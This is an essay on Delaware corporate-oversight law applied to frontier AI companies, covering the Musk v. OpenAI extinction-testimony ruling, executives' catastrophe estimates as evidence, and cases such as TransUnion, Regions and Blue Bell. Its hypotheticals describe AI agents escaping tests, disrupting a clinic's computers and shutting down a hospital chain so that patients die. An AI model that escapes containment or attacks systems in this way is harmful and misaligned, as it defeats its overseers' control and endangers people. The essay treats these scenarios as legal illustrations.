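### The extinction testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

The same order is better known for its ruling on extinction. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit, and he claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its mission by turning it into a for-profit company. He hired Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, to explain what was at stake.

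OpenAI moved to exclude Stuart Russell. In its motion, it called him a "prominent AI doomer" and described his views as "dystopian," "speculative," and "alarmist," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that OpenAI had earlier served with a sweeping subpoena, pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed the extinction statement of May 2023.

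The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, rejected most of the motion. She let Russell testify that AI is powerful, that it poses substantial risks unless people learn to control it better, and that companies have strong incentives to press ahead anyway. She excluded his fourth opinion, that the risks could become "potentially catastrophic" if nobody dealt with them. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability of extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own. The judge wrote that an expert can't be a mere conduit for hearsay. She added that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the value of an opinion based on unsupported numbers.

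Musk's lawyer Steve Molo tried again on April 30, telling the judge, "We all could die because of AI." NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that she replied that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", but that a federal court might hold one someday. After Musk himself told the jury that AI could kill everyone, the judge called a break and, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, instructed him "not to talk about extinction again". Russell still gave the jury a long list of dangers, including discrimination and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis. Ortutay and O'Brien's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that he also warned of a "winner take all" struggle between companies. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and he has said he will appeal.

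Defense lawyers in an oversight suit would surely cite the ruling, but it is weak authority. It is one trial judge's evidence ruling, which no other court has to follow. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI had kept its commitments to a donor, and the odds of extinction had little bearing on that. Unfair prejudice is mainly a concern with jurors, and the Delaware Court of Chancery has no juries. The excluded numbers were also second-hand. An executive's own estimate, offered against that executive, raises no hearsay problem and requires no expert testimony.

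The ruling is a bigger problem for the four nonprofits suing in San Francisco, because what one company's leader said about his or her fears is ordinary hearsay in a claim against another company.

Gonzalez Rogers was surely right that a probability unsupported by analysis proves very little about the world, but it may still prove something about the person who gave it.

### Speculation, advocacy or marketing

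How much a warning proves about the executive who gave it depends on whether the executive meant it. Defense lawyers could say that the executive was guessing about a distant technology, arguing for regulation, or trying to sell a product. People have long suspected AI companies of the last, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful and so worth a lot of money. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has argued that apocalyptic warnings are themselves dangerous and that the AI chief executives who issue them have "a god complex", according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. Even if he is right about their vanity, they may still believe their warnings.

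OpenAI's motion against Russell falls short of proving that Altman never meant what he signed. A person can believe that the world should take extinction seriously and also that nobody can estimate its odds well enough to put them before a jury. The words "doomer" and "alarmist" are harder to reconcile with Altman's signature, but lawyers wrote the motion, and they use such words about the other side's experts.

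In a later oversight suit, shareholders could quote the motion to argue that OpenAI takes the danger seriously only when convenient, and directors could quote it to show that the company regarded talk of extinction as speculation. Courts sometimes stop a party who won with one argument from relying on its opposite in a later case. But Gonzalez Rogers did not rule that the danger was imaginary, so the directors could probably still argue either way.

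Even if it succeeded, the marketing defense would create other legal risks for the executive. An executive who testifies that the warnings were a sales pitch is admitting to having misled the public, which would interest Florida's attorney general. In California, the admission could also amount to a violation of SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. It could also make it harder to persuade a judge that the executive acted in good faith. Advocacy is a much safer explanation. The 2023 statement asked the world to make the risk a global priority, and people seeking a government's attention tend to choose strong words.

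Private writing would be better evidence of sincerity than any interview. In January 2018 Brockman emailed Musk and OpenAI's other founders that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". Weeks later he wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He may well have meant both sentences. The Center for AI Safety reports that the journal became key evidence at the Musk trial. A judge could learn more from a similar note by a chief executive about safety testing than from a decade of speeches, but shareholders rarely see such notes before the motion to dismiss, because until then they normally get only formal board records.

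The shareholders must also show that an executive believed the warning and did nothing about it, but doing nothing is a reason to doubt the belief. Ortutay and O'Brien quote Gonzalez Rogers making a similar point about Musk, who professes to fear AI but, "despite these risks, is creating a company that is in the exact same space". AI executives usually answer that a careful company at the frontier is better than a careless one. This answer makes their sincerity easier to believe, but it also gives them a good-faith reason for carrying on.

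On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favor. The judge would therefore probably infer that an executive who has repeated a warning for years believes it, though a trial might later show otherwise.

### A sincere fear and a known duty

Even if the judge accepts that the chief executive meant every word, the shareholders still need to show that the executive knew of a duty and neglected it. Fearing one's own product is not among the four forms of corporate bad faith that Robert Rhee lists in another CLS Blue Sky Blog post: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of law, failure of oversight, and waste.

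An executive's attitude toward the law can be strong evidence of bad faith. Massey Energy was a coal company whose mine in West Virginia exploded in 2010, killing 29 people. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's Boeing opinion, shareholders alleged that Massey's chief executive dominated the board, "knowingly flouted applicable miner safety laws" and had the company take an openly aggressive attitude toward its regulators. Based on those allegations, a judge in 2011 found it reasonably conceivable that the company's leaders had acted in bad faith. Boeing's shareholders tried to make the same kind of claim by attacking the company's production targets. Zurn rejected the comparison because they did not allege any defiance of the law, or even that the targets were illegal.

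AI executives who predict catastrophe usually also ask for more regulation, so it would be unreasonable to treat their warnings as contempt for legal duties.

A less dramatic statement about the company's own obligations would be more useful as evidence. If a chief executive told an interviewer, "We ought to be testing for this before every release, and we aren't," a judge could infer that the executive knew of a duty and knew the company was failing to perform it. The September 2026 calls for a slowdown come closer to such an admission than any estimate of the odds of catastrophe. But the leaders called for rules that would bind every company, and did not say that their own companies were neglecting an existing duty.

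### From the chief executive to the directors

Even a confession by the chief executive would not prove the case against the board, because Delaware judges reject group pleading, in which a complaint refers to "the directors" collectively without distinguishing what each one knew and did.

In May 2026, for example, Will ruled in a case about BERA, a struggling software company that owed its lender CIBC more than $7 million. According to the complaint, BERA's chief executive interfered with potential buyers, the higher bids collapsed, and CIBC recovered only $650,000 in a foreclosure sale. CIBC sued the directors on BERA's behalf, partly for failing to supervise the chief executive. It alleged that they "must have known" what he was doing because they attended board meetings and took part in managing the company. Will regarded that as speculation and dismissed the claims against the directors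 (Jenkins, 2026, *Fiduciary Duties*), but allowed CIBC's separate claims against the chief executive for interfering with the sale to go ahead. Although CIBC had not framed its case as an oversight claim, the reasoning about what directors knew would apply equally to one.

Zurn wrote in the Boeing case that judges decide demand futility "claim by claim, director by director". Boeing had twelve directors, so the shareholders needed to disqualify at least six. At an AI company with nine directors, shareholders would have to disqualify five, and the chief executive is only one of them. For each of the other four, the shareholders would need to allege what that director read or heard, when, and why the director must have understood it as a call to act.

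The chief executive's belief can't be attributed to the other directors. Intelligent people disagree widely about the risk of extinction, and a board may well include someone who thinks the chief executive exaggerates. A director who honestly holds that view has not ignored a red flag by failing to act on an interview. Even if that view is foolish, the director has at most breached the duty of care.

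Shareholders might try to rely on another court's finding of intent, as Boeing's shareholders did. They had also sued in federal court in Virginia, alleging that the directors were responsible for misleading statements about the company's safety oversight. Those claims had survived a motion to dismiss, including one for securities fraud, which requires intent or something close to it. The shareholders argued that directors who faced liability in Virginia could not judge the Delaware claims impartially.

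Zurn acknowledged that the argument had worked in two cases. In one, a federal court had found strong signs of fraud in insider trading at the home builder Toll Brothers, and the Delaware suit was about essentially the same trades. In the other, a federal court had twice found enough evidence that leaders of Fitbit, the fitness tracker maker, knew a product did not work as well as the company claimed, and the Delaware suit depended on that same knowledge.

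Boeing's case differed in that the Virginia order contained no detailed findings about what the directors knew. The intent at issue was also different, because the federal claims concerned what Boeing told investors about its oversight, while the Delaware claims concerned the oversight itself. A director can approve an overconfident statement about safety and still be trying to supervise the company.

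This matters for AI because investors will probably bring securities suits first. If a court found that an AI company's directors had knowingly overstated its safeguards, shareholders suing in Delaware would still have to show that the same directors had knowingly neglected their duty. A finding that the directors had concealed reports of escaping agents would be more useful, since it would show that they had read the reports. Claims over errors in a registration statement, such as the one Anthropic filed, would help least because they generally don't require proof of intent.

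### What officers owe

The speaker is usually an officer, and until 2023 it was unclear whether officers, like directors, had a duty of oversight. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's, had consciously ignored red flags about sexual harassment there. He argued that the duty applied only to directors. In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery disagreed, holding that the reasons for the duty apply "equally, if not to a greater degree, to officers".

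An officer normally has to oversee his or her own area and report serious problems upward, and a chief executive's area is the whole company. If a chief executive described a specific danger to a journalist but left it out of the next board briefing, shareholders could use the interview to argue that the executive had knowingly failed to report it. The omission would tend to excuse the outside directors, who could say that nobody told them about the danger.

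But the standard is no easier to meet. The McDonald's ruling, as quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie, holds officers liable for oversight failures only if they "consciously ignore red flags" or consciously fail to make a good-faith effort to set up information systems. The scooter maker Segway sued one of its own former officers for poor oversight and lost in December 2023. Proskauer's *Delaware Chancery Court Holds That High Standard for Oversight Liability Applies* explains that the claim required bad faith, and that gross negligence or even recklessness was not enough.

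Shareholders can also sue an officer for breaching the duty of care, and they need to prove only gross negligence. The exculpation clause protects directors from damages for such a breach. Officers had no such protection until 2022, when Delaware amended section 102(b)(7) to let companies give them some. But the Delaware Code still forbids a company to protect an officer "in any action by or in the right of the corporation", which includes derivative suits. An officer may therefore still be liable to the company for breaching the duty of care, a conclusion also found in a commentary on JD Supra.

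A company's charter cannot protect officers from claims of gross negligence in derivative suits. It can protect them only in suits that shareholders bring on their own behalf, and only if they are senior officers, such as the chief executive, the finance chief or the top lawyer. A chief executive who also sits on the board keeps a director's protection for actions taken as a director. A gross negligence claim against that person in a derivative suit would therefore have to challenge a management decision, such as overruling the safety team, rather than a board vote.

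A public risk estimate fits this claim much better than a claim against the board. Gross negligence is close to recklessness, so what the executive knew about the risk matters a great deal. A chief executive who has put the odds of catastrophe at 10% can hardly deny knowing of the risk or call it trivial. The words are the defendant's own, so there is no hearsay problem, and the shareholders don't have to guess what anyone else believed. They also don't have to show that the executive knew of a duty and chose to neglect it.

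The estimate still proves only part of the claim. Suppose that in the pathogen case, the company's testers asked for two more weeks to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the chief executive refused in order to launch before a competitor. The refusal would be the reckless act, and the interview would help to show that the executive understood the stakes. Without such a decision, the shareholders could show only that the executive worried about AI in general and that a disaster happened later. They would need a fact like the one Florida alleges, that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing.

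Shareholders may be unable to bring the claim that fits the evidence best. It belongs to the company, so the board decides whether to pursue it unless a demand that it sue would be futile. Boeing's shareholders sued thirteen officers as well as the directors and argued that there was "no daylight" between the failures of the two groups. Once Zurn found the directors capable of judging a demand, she dismissed the claims against the officers too. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court also dismissed the whole McDonald's suit in March 2023, five weeks after ruling that officers owe a duty of oversight.

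Shareholders can get around this by showing that at least half the directors lack independence from the chief executive. If the executive faces a substantial likelihood of liability for gross negligence, directors who are beholden to that executive can't judge the claim impartially. A strong case about one person's recklessness could in principle proceed even if the directors did nothing wrong, but it is hard to show that directors are beholden. In the *Zuckerberg* case, the Delaware Supreme Court left the decision to Facebook's board even though Mark Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes.

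The company itself does not face this obstacle, as Segway's suit shows. A new board could sue a former chief executive after a disaster, and so could a trustee if the company went bankrupt. The statute's bar on protecting officers also covers actions "by" the corporation, so the company might use the old interviews as evidence against its former executive.

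## What a board must have failed to do

Shareholders who can prove that most of the directors read and understood a serious warning must still show that the directors knowingly failed to respond. A slow, clumsy or unsuccessful response usually defeats the claim. Two recent Delaware cases, one about the credit bureau TransUnion and the other about Regions Bank, show how judges distinguish a poor response from a knowing failure to respond. In both, a federal regulator accused the company of misleading its customers, and the company kept profiting from the disputed practice long after its board learned of the problem. The court dismissed the case against TransUnion's directors but not the one against Regions' directors.

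### TransUnion's font size

In January 2017 TransUnion signed a settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau had found that the company misled people about its credit scores and moved them from "free" trials into paid subscriptions. TransUnion paid a $3 million penalty, set aside $13.9 million for customers and drew up a plan to change its advertising. Its outside lawyer, who used to work in the bureau's enforcement division, advised that it could wait to carry out the plan until the bureau said it had no objection, which the bureau never did. The company's general counsel passed this advice to the board at least five times.

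In May 2019, more than two years after the settlement, the bureau told TransUnion that the terms had applied all along and that the company might be breaking them. The bureau sued in 2022. Shareholders then sued the directors, arguing that the board had put profit ahead of the law.

Will (2024) dismissed *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation*. By then the dispute had narrowed to small details: a heading in 19.63-point type instead of 24-point, a disclaimer that said "may not" where the regulator wanted "not likely", and a check box missing from advertisements on other companies' websites. Will accepted that TransUnion should ideally have acted sooner, that the directors knew what the regulator thought, and that the company may have profited. But Will wrote that "[i]mperfect compliance is not bad faith", and the board had received regular updates on the company's efforts to comply.

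The lawyer's advice seems to have been wrong, since a federal judge had already rejected TransUnion's argument that the settlement took effect only once the bureau approved the plan. Relying on that advice did not make the directors liable, because Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care.

Will might have been less forgiving if the violations had endangered anyone. But the rule in the opinion, that "an inadequate, delayed, or misguided response to red flags" cannot support a claim of disloyalty, is not limited to trivial violations. The opinion cites the Marriott cybersecurity case, in which the directors won even though the repairs were "probably too slow". An AI company's directors who learn that agents are escaping from tests and approve a repair that fails would be in much the same position.

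### Twenty months at Regions Bank

Regions often approved a customer's purchase when there was enough money in the account, then processed other payments first. If the account was short by the time the purchase went through, the bank charged an overdraft fee. The bank paid about $141 million to customers and a $50 million penalty. The shareholder who sued wants the directors to repay the whole $191 million personally.

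On paper, the board's response looked a lot like TransUnion's. In October 2019 two board committees resolved to change the order in which the bank processed payments. The former company lawyer's draft complaint, which said the fees were illegal, arrived in November. The company hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm sent the audit committee a memorandum in late December. Yet the bank went on charging the fees until July 2021, about 20 months after the complaint arrived. (Weinstein and colleagues put the delay at eighteen months, but the dates in the ruling don't support that.)

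McCormick let the claim proceed because Regions had allegedly delayed in order to protect its revenue. The bureau had found that Regions "could have stopped charging these fees sooner" but kept charging them while it looked for other revenue to replace them. Hiring a law firm did not get the claim against the directors dismissed, because the company had blacked out most of the firm's memorandum before giving it to the shareholder. That left it unclear what the lawyers recommended and whether the board followed their advice.

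A lawyer told TransUnion's directors they could wait, while Regions' directors allegedly waited because the fees were profitable, even though a lawyer had told them the fees were illegal. The length of the delay can't explain the different results, because TransUnion's delay was longer.

Regions is a narrow precedent, though. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Denying Application to Certify Interlocutory Appeal*, written a month after the ruling, McCormick conceded that it is generally difficult to tell good-faith delay from bad-faith delay. This case differed because a regulator had investigated for years and concluded that the delay was intentional, which McCormick called an "unusual fact." The regulator's finding was also about the bank, so it takes a further inference to conclude that the directors shared the bank's motive. The former lawyer's complaint supports that inference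 because in it the lawyer told the board that executives were stalling to protect revenue.

No court has found the Regions directors liable. The bank denied the bureau's findings when it settled, and the directors can still contest them. The latest reported ruling in the case is the Delaware Supreme Court's December 2025 order in *Turner v. Brewer*, which refused an early appeal.

Shareholders of an AI company would need evidence comparable to the bureau's finding. A judgment explaining why managers held back an incident report would be enough, and a candid email might be too.

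### Breaking the law on purpose

The shareholder in the Regions case also accused the directors of deliberately breaking the law for profit, which is a more serious claim. McCormick did not decide it. Lawyers call it a Massey claim, after the coal company whose leaders allegedly broke mine safety law on purpose to produce more coal.

Delaware lets people form corporations only for lawful business, so directors have no authority to make money illegally. A Delaware court wrote in its 2011 Massey ruling that "the law does not charter lawbreakers" (quoted by Weinstein and colleagues).

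TransUnion's shareholders argued that Massey gave them a separate claim, and that the board's knowledge of the company's shortcomings proved deliberate lawbreaking. Will replied that Massey is an extreme version of the ordinary oversight claim and that a sincere effort to comply defeats both. The violations must also be serious and concern laws central to the company's business. One of Will's examples is a 2012 ruling, later reversed on other grounds, about the drug company Allergan, whose board had allegedly approved a business plan that depended on promoting a drug for unapproved uses. The company pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and paid $375 million in criminal fines.

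To use Massey, shareholders of an AI company would have to prove that its directors decided to break an important law, but not that its models might destroy the world. Without such a decision, Massey does not apply, even if the company knowingly takes an enormous risk.

### Teligent and the Blue Bell trial

A board that never set up a way to receive safety information can't easily argue that it responded badly but in good faith. Teligent, a New Jersey generic drug maker, had to follow federal manufacturing rules, but its board had no committee responsible for compliance with them, and its audit committee dealt only with securities law. The Food and Drug Administration sent warning letters, consultants failed to fix the problems, and in October 2021 the company filed for bankruptcy.

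In September 2025 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim that Teligent's board had no reporting system. The directors argued that managers had sometimes told them about regulatory problems. The court answered that a board has not met its minimum duty if managers decide whether and when to report (Bonadurer, 2026, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*). By that reasoning, a board does not have a reporting system if it hears about safety only when the chief executive thinks it important enough to mention.

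In the same ruling, the court dismissed the red-flag claim against the directors because they had not been fully informed about what the warning letters meant. Evidence that a board heard almost nothing about safety makes it harder for shareholders to show that the directors knowingly ignored a danger.

The oversight claims against Teligent's chief executive and chief scientific officer survived, but a separate claim that officers breached their duty of care did not. Bonadurer explains that oversight liability requires bad faith. This makes it riskier for shareholders to accuse an AI executive of gross negligence merely for failing to tell the board something.

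Teligent itself became the plaintiff after its bankruptcy, so nobody had to show demand futility, as plaintiffs in most oversight suits must. The former directors asked this year for permission to seek judgment without a trial, arguing that the documents proved they had some kind of reporting system. In August, McCormick (2026) refused permission on that point in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* but let them argue that part of the suit came too late.

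Blue Bell is the first oversight case that Delaware's Court of Chancery has tried to the end; the Meta case settled during trial. Jack Marchand, the shareholder who sued, died in 2022, and his estate took over the case. Unusually, a special committee of Blue Bell's board investigated the claims, decided they were worth pursuing, and later handed them back to the estate.

The trial began on February 24, 2026, before Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook. Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026) reports that Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, defended the company's oversight by describing production meetings twice a week, monthly board meetings with detailed minutes, and an open door for managers with concerns. Two days later, the executive who had run quality control during the 2015 outbreak testified that the company had found possible listeria in its ice cream in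 2011, but that the chief executive stopped further testing and sold the products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026).

That testimony is bad for the chief executive, but it could help or hurt the other directors. If nobody told them about the 2011 results, they did not ignore a red flag, but they also had no dependable way of learning that their ice cream might be contaminated. The Delaware Supreme Court had noted the same gap in 2019. The complaint described positive listeria tests at some plants, but the board minutes contained no sign that anyone had told the directors, according to Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (2019).

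The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors "highly probable" but reported that days of their testimony had "raised the court's eyebrows". Cook had apparently not ruled by early December.

A decision would resolve questions that pleadings cannot, such as what evidence proves bad faith after both sides have called witnesses. In the Regions order, McCormick quotes an earlier opinion's statement that even the elements of liability "are unsettled", including how closely the directors' inaction must be connected to the harm.

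The Court of Chancery has dismissed nearly 80% of oversight suits since *Marchand*, by McCormick's count. Those that survive can end in large settlements. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) lists settlements of $190 million at Meta and $111 million at Cencora, the drug distributor formerly called AmerisourceBergen. But in another suit against AmerisourceBergen's directors, the board made a new director the sole member of a committee, which concluded that the case was not worth pursuing. The court accepted that conclusion and dismissed the case in 2023.

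### The argument from rivals

An AI company's directors would probably say they carried on despite the danger because stopping would have let a less careful company take the lead. If the company broke no law, this is a good defense, and the judge would not have to decide whether they were right.

The "better us than them" argument can justify continuing to develop AI, but it can't explain why a board would not want to hear about escaped AI agents. It also assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals, and a board that receives no safety reports hasn't checked whether that is true.

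The directors' defense would be stronger if they had tested the argument before anyone sued. They might have asked how close the rivals were, or whether the company could spend six more weeks on safety work. They might also have turned down a shortcut that a competitor had taken. If the minutes record discussion of rivals only when the safety team asks for more time, a judge may reasonably suspect that the argument is an excuse.

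The argument is much weaker if the company is breaking the law. A footnote in the TransUnion opinion cites earlier rulings that directors may not run a company illegally even if they believe doing so will be profitable. AI directors could answer that they wanted to protect the public, not to make money, but this probably wouldn't help them, because the *Disney* definition of bad faith includes acting with intent to break positive law and makes no exception for good motives. Massey's leaders could have made a similar argument, that a more dangerous mine would have produced the coal if theirs had not.

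A safety law would also bind nobody if every company could excuse its own violation by pointing to careless competitors. Competition from countries where the law doesn't apply makes the complaint more sympathetic and is a reason to ask legislators to change the law, but the company has to obey it until they do.

Directors who think a law is misguided can also challenge it in court or ask lawyers whether it applies. If the lawyers honestly conclude that the company need not report an escape in which nobody was hurt, the directors can rely on that advice, as TransUnion's did. If the lawyers say the company must report it and the board waits because a competitor is about to launch a product, the case looks much more like Regions.

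### A chief executive who says 20%

Suppose the chief executive of a frontier AI company has publicly put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at 20%. The company is incorporated in Delaware and covered by California's SB 53. The minutes show that all nine directors discussed the estimate. The company's agents then break out of a test and shut down a hospital chain's computers. Several patients die, and the company pays $600 million in settlements. Shareholders sue the directors without asking the board first, so they must disqualify at least five of the nine.

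Their chances depend on what the board knew and did before that night. The table compares four versions of the story.

| Before the attack | Specific warning to the board | Earlier breach of law | Board's response | Likely result | Value of the 20% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further warning | None | None | Reviewed routine safety reports | Dismissed | Almost none |
| Repairs that failed | Reports of three escapes | None | Paused tests and hired experts | Dismissed | Very little |
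| A nine-month delay | Incident reports and legal advice | Failure to report an injury | Waited to finish a product | Probably survives, at least in part | Some |
| No board-level reporting | None | Possibly a duty to inform directors | None | Probably survives | The most |

If the directors had no warning beyond the chief executive's public estimate of the chance of catastrophe, the shareholders would almost certainly lose. The estimate reached every director but fails the other tests for a red flag. The board also had a reporting system, so the shareholders can't argue that it made no effort at oversight. The result would probably be the same if the chief executive had put the chance at 50%.

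In the version with failed repairs, managers told the board about three escapes in the previous year, none of which hurt anyone. The warnings were specific, and the escapes closely resembled the hospital attack. The directors paused the tests for a month, brought in outside experts and paid for new controls, but the controls didn't work. The shareholders would say that a 20% chance of catastrophe called for much more than a month's pause. They may be right, but they would be criticizing the quality of the response, and TransUnion protects even a poor one. The estimate is evidence that the directors understood the danger, but their response already shows that.

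The case would be closer if the directors had hired the experts and then ignored their report. A judge might conclude that they had hired the experts only for show, especially if they had discussed a 20% chance of catastrophe.

The nine-month delay begins with an accident at a clinic, where an escaped agent interferes with the computers and injures a patient. Because someone was hurt, SB 53 requires the company to report the incident within 15 days, but it doesn't. Its top lawyer tells the full board that the company is breaking the law, but the directors decide to wait to report until a new product is finished, because a report might frighten customers. The agents keep running with the same weakness. They attack the hospitals in the ninth month, days before the launch.

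This version meets nearly every requirement of an oversight claim. All nine directors knew about the danger and the violation, and they delayed for commercial reasons. Nine months is shorter than the delays at TransUnion and Regions, but that would hardly matter if the minutes recorded the reason for the delay. The judge would probably let the claim proceed. If the directors argued that a rival had been about to overtake them, they would confirm that they broke the law on purpose.

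The chief executive's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe is of some use here, because it makes it hard for the directors to call a late safety report a formality. They might otherwise try that defense, since TransUnion's directors benefited from the triviality of the violations in their case.

But the shareholders might not recover the $600 million. Regions paid the $191 million because of the illegal fees themselves. Here the company broke the law by failing to file a report, and the directors would argue that filing it would not have stopped the attack. The shareholders would have to show that keeping the clinic accident quiet and leaving the agents running were parts of the same decision. If they could not, the directors might be liable for little more than the fine for late reporting.

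Shareholders might also never learn about the lawyer's advice. Companies usually black out legal advice before handing over documents. The Regions shareholder was fortunate that a former company lawyer had put his views in a draft complaint. Weinstein and colleagues add that recent amendments to Delaware's corporate law narrow shareholders' access to company records.

In the last version, the board has no safety committee and no schedule for safety reports. The chief executive occasionally mentions safety, and the directors never ask for more. The shareholders could not bring a red-flag claim, because nobody told the directors about any escapes. But they could argue, as in the Blue Bell and Teligent cases, that the board made no good-faith effort to oversee its most important risk. SB 53 would help the shareholders if employees had filed anonymous safety reports, since the company must pass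 those on to directors.

No Delaware court has yet decided whether the safety of frontier models is mission critical, and a chief executive's estimate of the risk is most useful as evidence on that question. If the chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the directors have discussed the figure, they would find it hard to deny that safety is mission critical, or to claim that it never occurred to them to ask for safety reports.

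Even so, the board could greatly improve its position with little effort. SolarWinds' directors won after a single committee briefing on cybersecurity. A judge might expect more of a board whose product could kill people, but one recorded safety briefing would let these directors argue that they had tried. They would also benefit if a court relied on Kruse's open door to rule for Blue Bell's directors.

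## Whether legal exposure makes executives say less

A public estimate like the 20% in the hospital example can help shareholders but does little for the directors, so a cautious lawyer would tell the chief executive to stop giving odds. If executives take that advice, people outside the lawsuit will know less about the danger, because legislators, employees and the public learn about it partly from those who run the companies.

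### What a frank warning gains and costs

Executives benefit considerably from talking openly about catastrophe. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work for someone who shares the worry. Legislators are more likely to trust a company that admits its product is dangerous, which gives the executive more say over the rules. Warnings evidently did not scare investors away from Anthropic, which has been one of the most outspoken companies on the subject. It ended its first day of trading, November 19, 2026, with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026).

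The legal cost of one more warning looks tiny by comparison. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an accident that costs the company $600 million, and that a damning interview raises the shareholders' chance of recovering the whole sum by two percentage points. The interview adds $600,000 to the directors' expected liability. These figures are invented, but even a cost a hundred times higher would be trivial for a company of Anthropic's size.

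In an oversight suit, however, the directors or their insurers pay, not the company. Directors' insurance does not cover dishonesty or intentional misconduct, as Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) note in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*. The company gains trust and recruits from the warnings, while outside directors who never gave an interview carry part of the legal risk. Pressure to say less is therefore more likely to come from those directors and their lawyers than from the chief executive.

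Lawyers have their own reasons to advise caution, since a client may blame them for a statement quoted in a complaint but rarely for the trust the company lost by leaving it out. They would usually advise executives to talk about the industry instead of the company's own models, avoid numbers, mention safeguards whenever they mention risks, and never describe a specific weakness that hasn't been fixed.

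Most of this advice would make little difference to an oversight claim, because general predictions of disaster are weak evidence. The advice about specific weaknesses would make a large difference, and would also do the most damage to safety. An executive who followed it could keep warning of catastrophe in general terms while saying nothing about a recent failed test.

The harm from silence depends on who goes silent. If executives stop speaking in public, voters and legislators lose a warning, but the company's engineers can still fix what they find. If employees stop writing problems down, the engineers may not learn of a fault and the directors can't ask about it. Vaguer wording is the hardest to notice, because people still appear to be reporting problems. A director who reads that an agent "did not behave as intended" may not realize that it broke into another company's computers.

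### General Motors' banned words

General Motors knew for more than a decade about a faulty ignition switch that could shut off a moving car. It recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014, and the US auto safety regulator fined it $35 million for reporting the defect late. The regulator also released a 2008 GM training document listing 68 words for employees to avoid when writing about possible safety problems, including "apocalyptic", "catastrophic" and "defect". According to the Associated Press' *GM recall investigation reveals banned words*, the document warned that "defect" could "be regarded as a legal admission". Employees were to write "does not perform to design" instead, and to replace "safety" with "potential safety implications", according to ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*

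Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who investigated the affair for GM, found that some employees went further than the list required and took no notes at critical safety meetings, because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes this part of his report. The regulator, NHTSA (2014), considered several of the discouraged words essential and concluded that something was "very wrong with the company's values".

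W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, thinks fear of juries produced this culture. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, points out that juries had repeatedly punished carmakers, including GM, for writing down their analyses of dangerous designs. The explanation is plausible, and the remark about legal admissions supports it, but Viscusi has no direct proof. GM was also a bureaucracy in which nobody wanted responsibility, so plainer language might not have led to an earlier recall. Employees used the term "GM salute" for crossing their arms and pointing at the people on either side.

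Still, GM's example shows how legal caution can spread from lawyers to engineers. An AI company could easily discourage its staff from using the terms "escape" and "loss of control".

### Forecasts after a lawsuit

The best measurements of how lawsuits affect what executives say come from accounting research on earnings forecasts, which companies publish voluntarily. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008) studied 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005 by investors who complained about a company's disclosures. After being sued, the companies were less likely to publish forecasts or hold conference calls about earnings. The forecasts they did publish had shorter horizons, fewer numbers and wider ranges. Their managers could still forecast as accurately as before, so they seem to have chosen to say less.

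In *Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?*, Billings and colleagues (2021) examined 654 lawsuits filed from 2001 through 2015, comparing the sued companies with similar ones that had not been sued and separating good news from bad. As in earlier research, the total number of forecasts fell after a lawsuit, but only good and neutral forecasts became less frequent, and these also came later. Warnings of poor earnings became more frequent and came earlier. Of the complaints, 43% accused managers of failing to give a warning, which helps explain the increase, since a manager sued for staying silent has good reason to speak up next time.

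A clear public warning of catastrophe is a defense in a securities suit, because an investor who bought shares after the warning can hardly claim to have been misled. In an oversight suit, the same warning is evidence that the directors knew of the danger.

Research on derivative suits is therefore a closer match. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states passed laws requiring shareholders to ask the board to act before filing any derivative suit, even when asking is futile. Boards usually refuse, and an earlier study found that such suits fell by about a third after the laws passed. (Delaware has no such law.) Bourveau and colleagues compared companies incorporated in these states with companies incorporated elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect.

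Companies disclosed more once derivative suits became harder to bring. They issued about 12% more earnings forecasts on the study's main measure, which is logarithmic, or about 29% more in raw numbers. Voluntary filings with the securities regulator rose by about 8%, and the section of the annual report in which managers discuss results grew by about 7%. Companies disclosed more good news and more bad news. The effect appeared mainly at companies that had been more likely to be sued and in industries with unpredictable results, such as frontier AI. If the same holds for AI companies, the threat of oversight suits makes executives say somewhat less but does not come close to silencing them.

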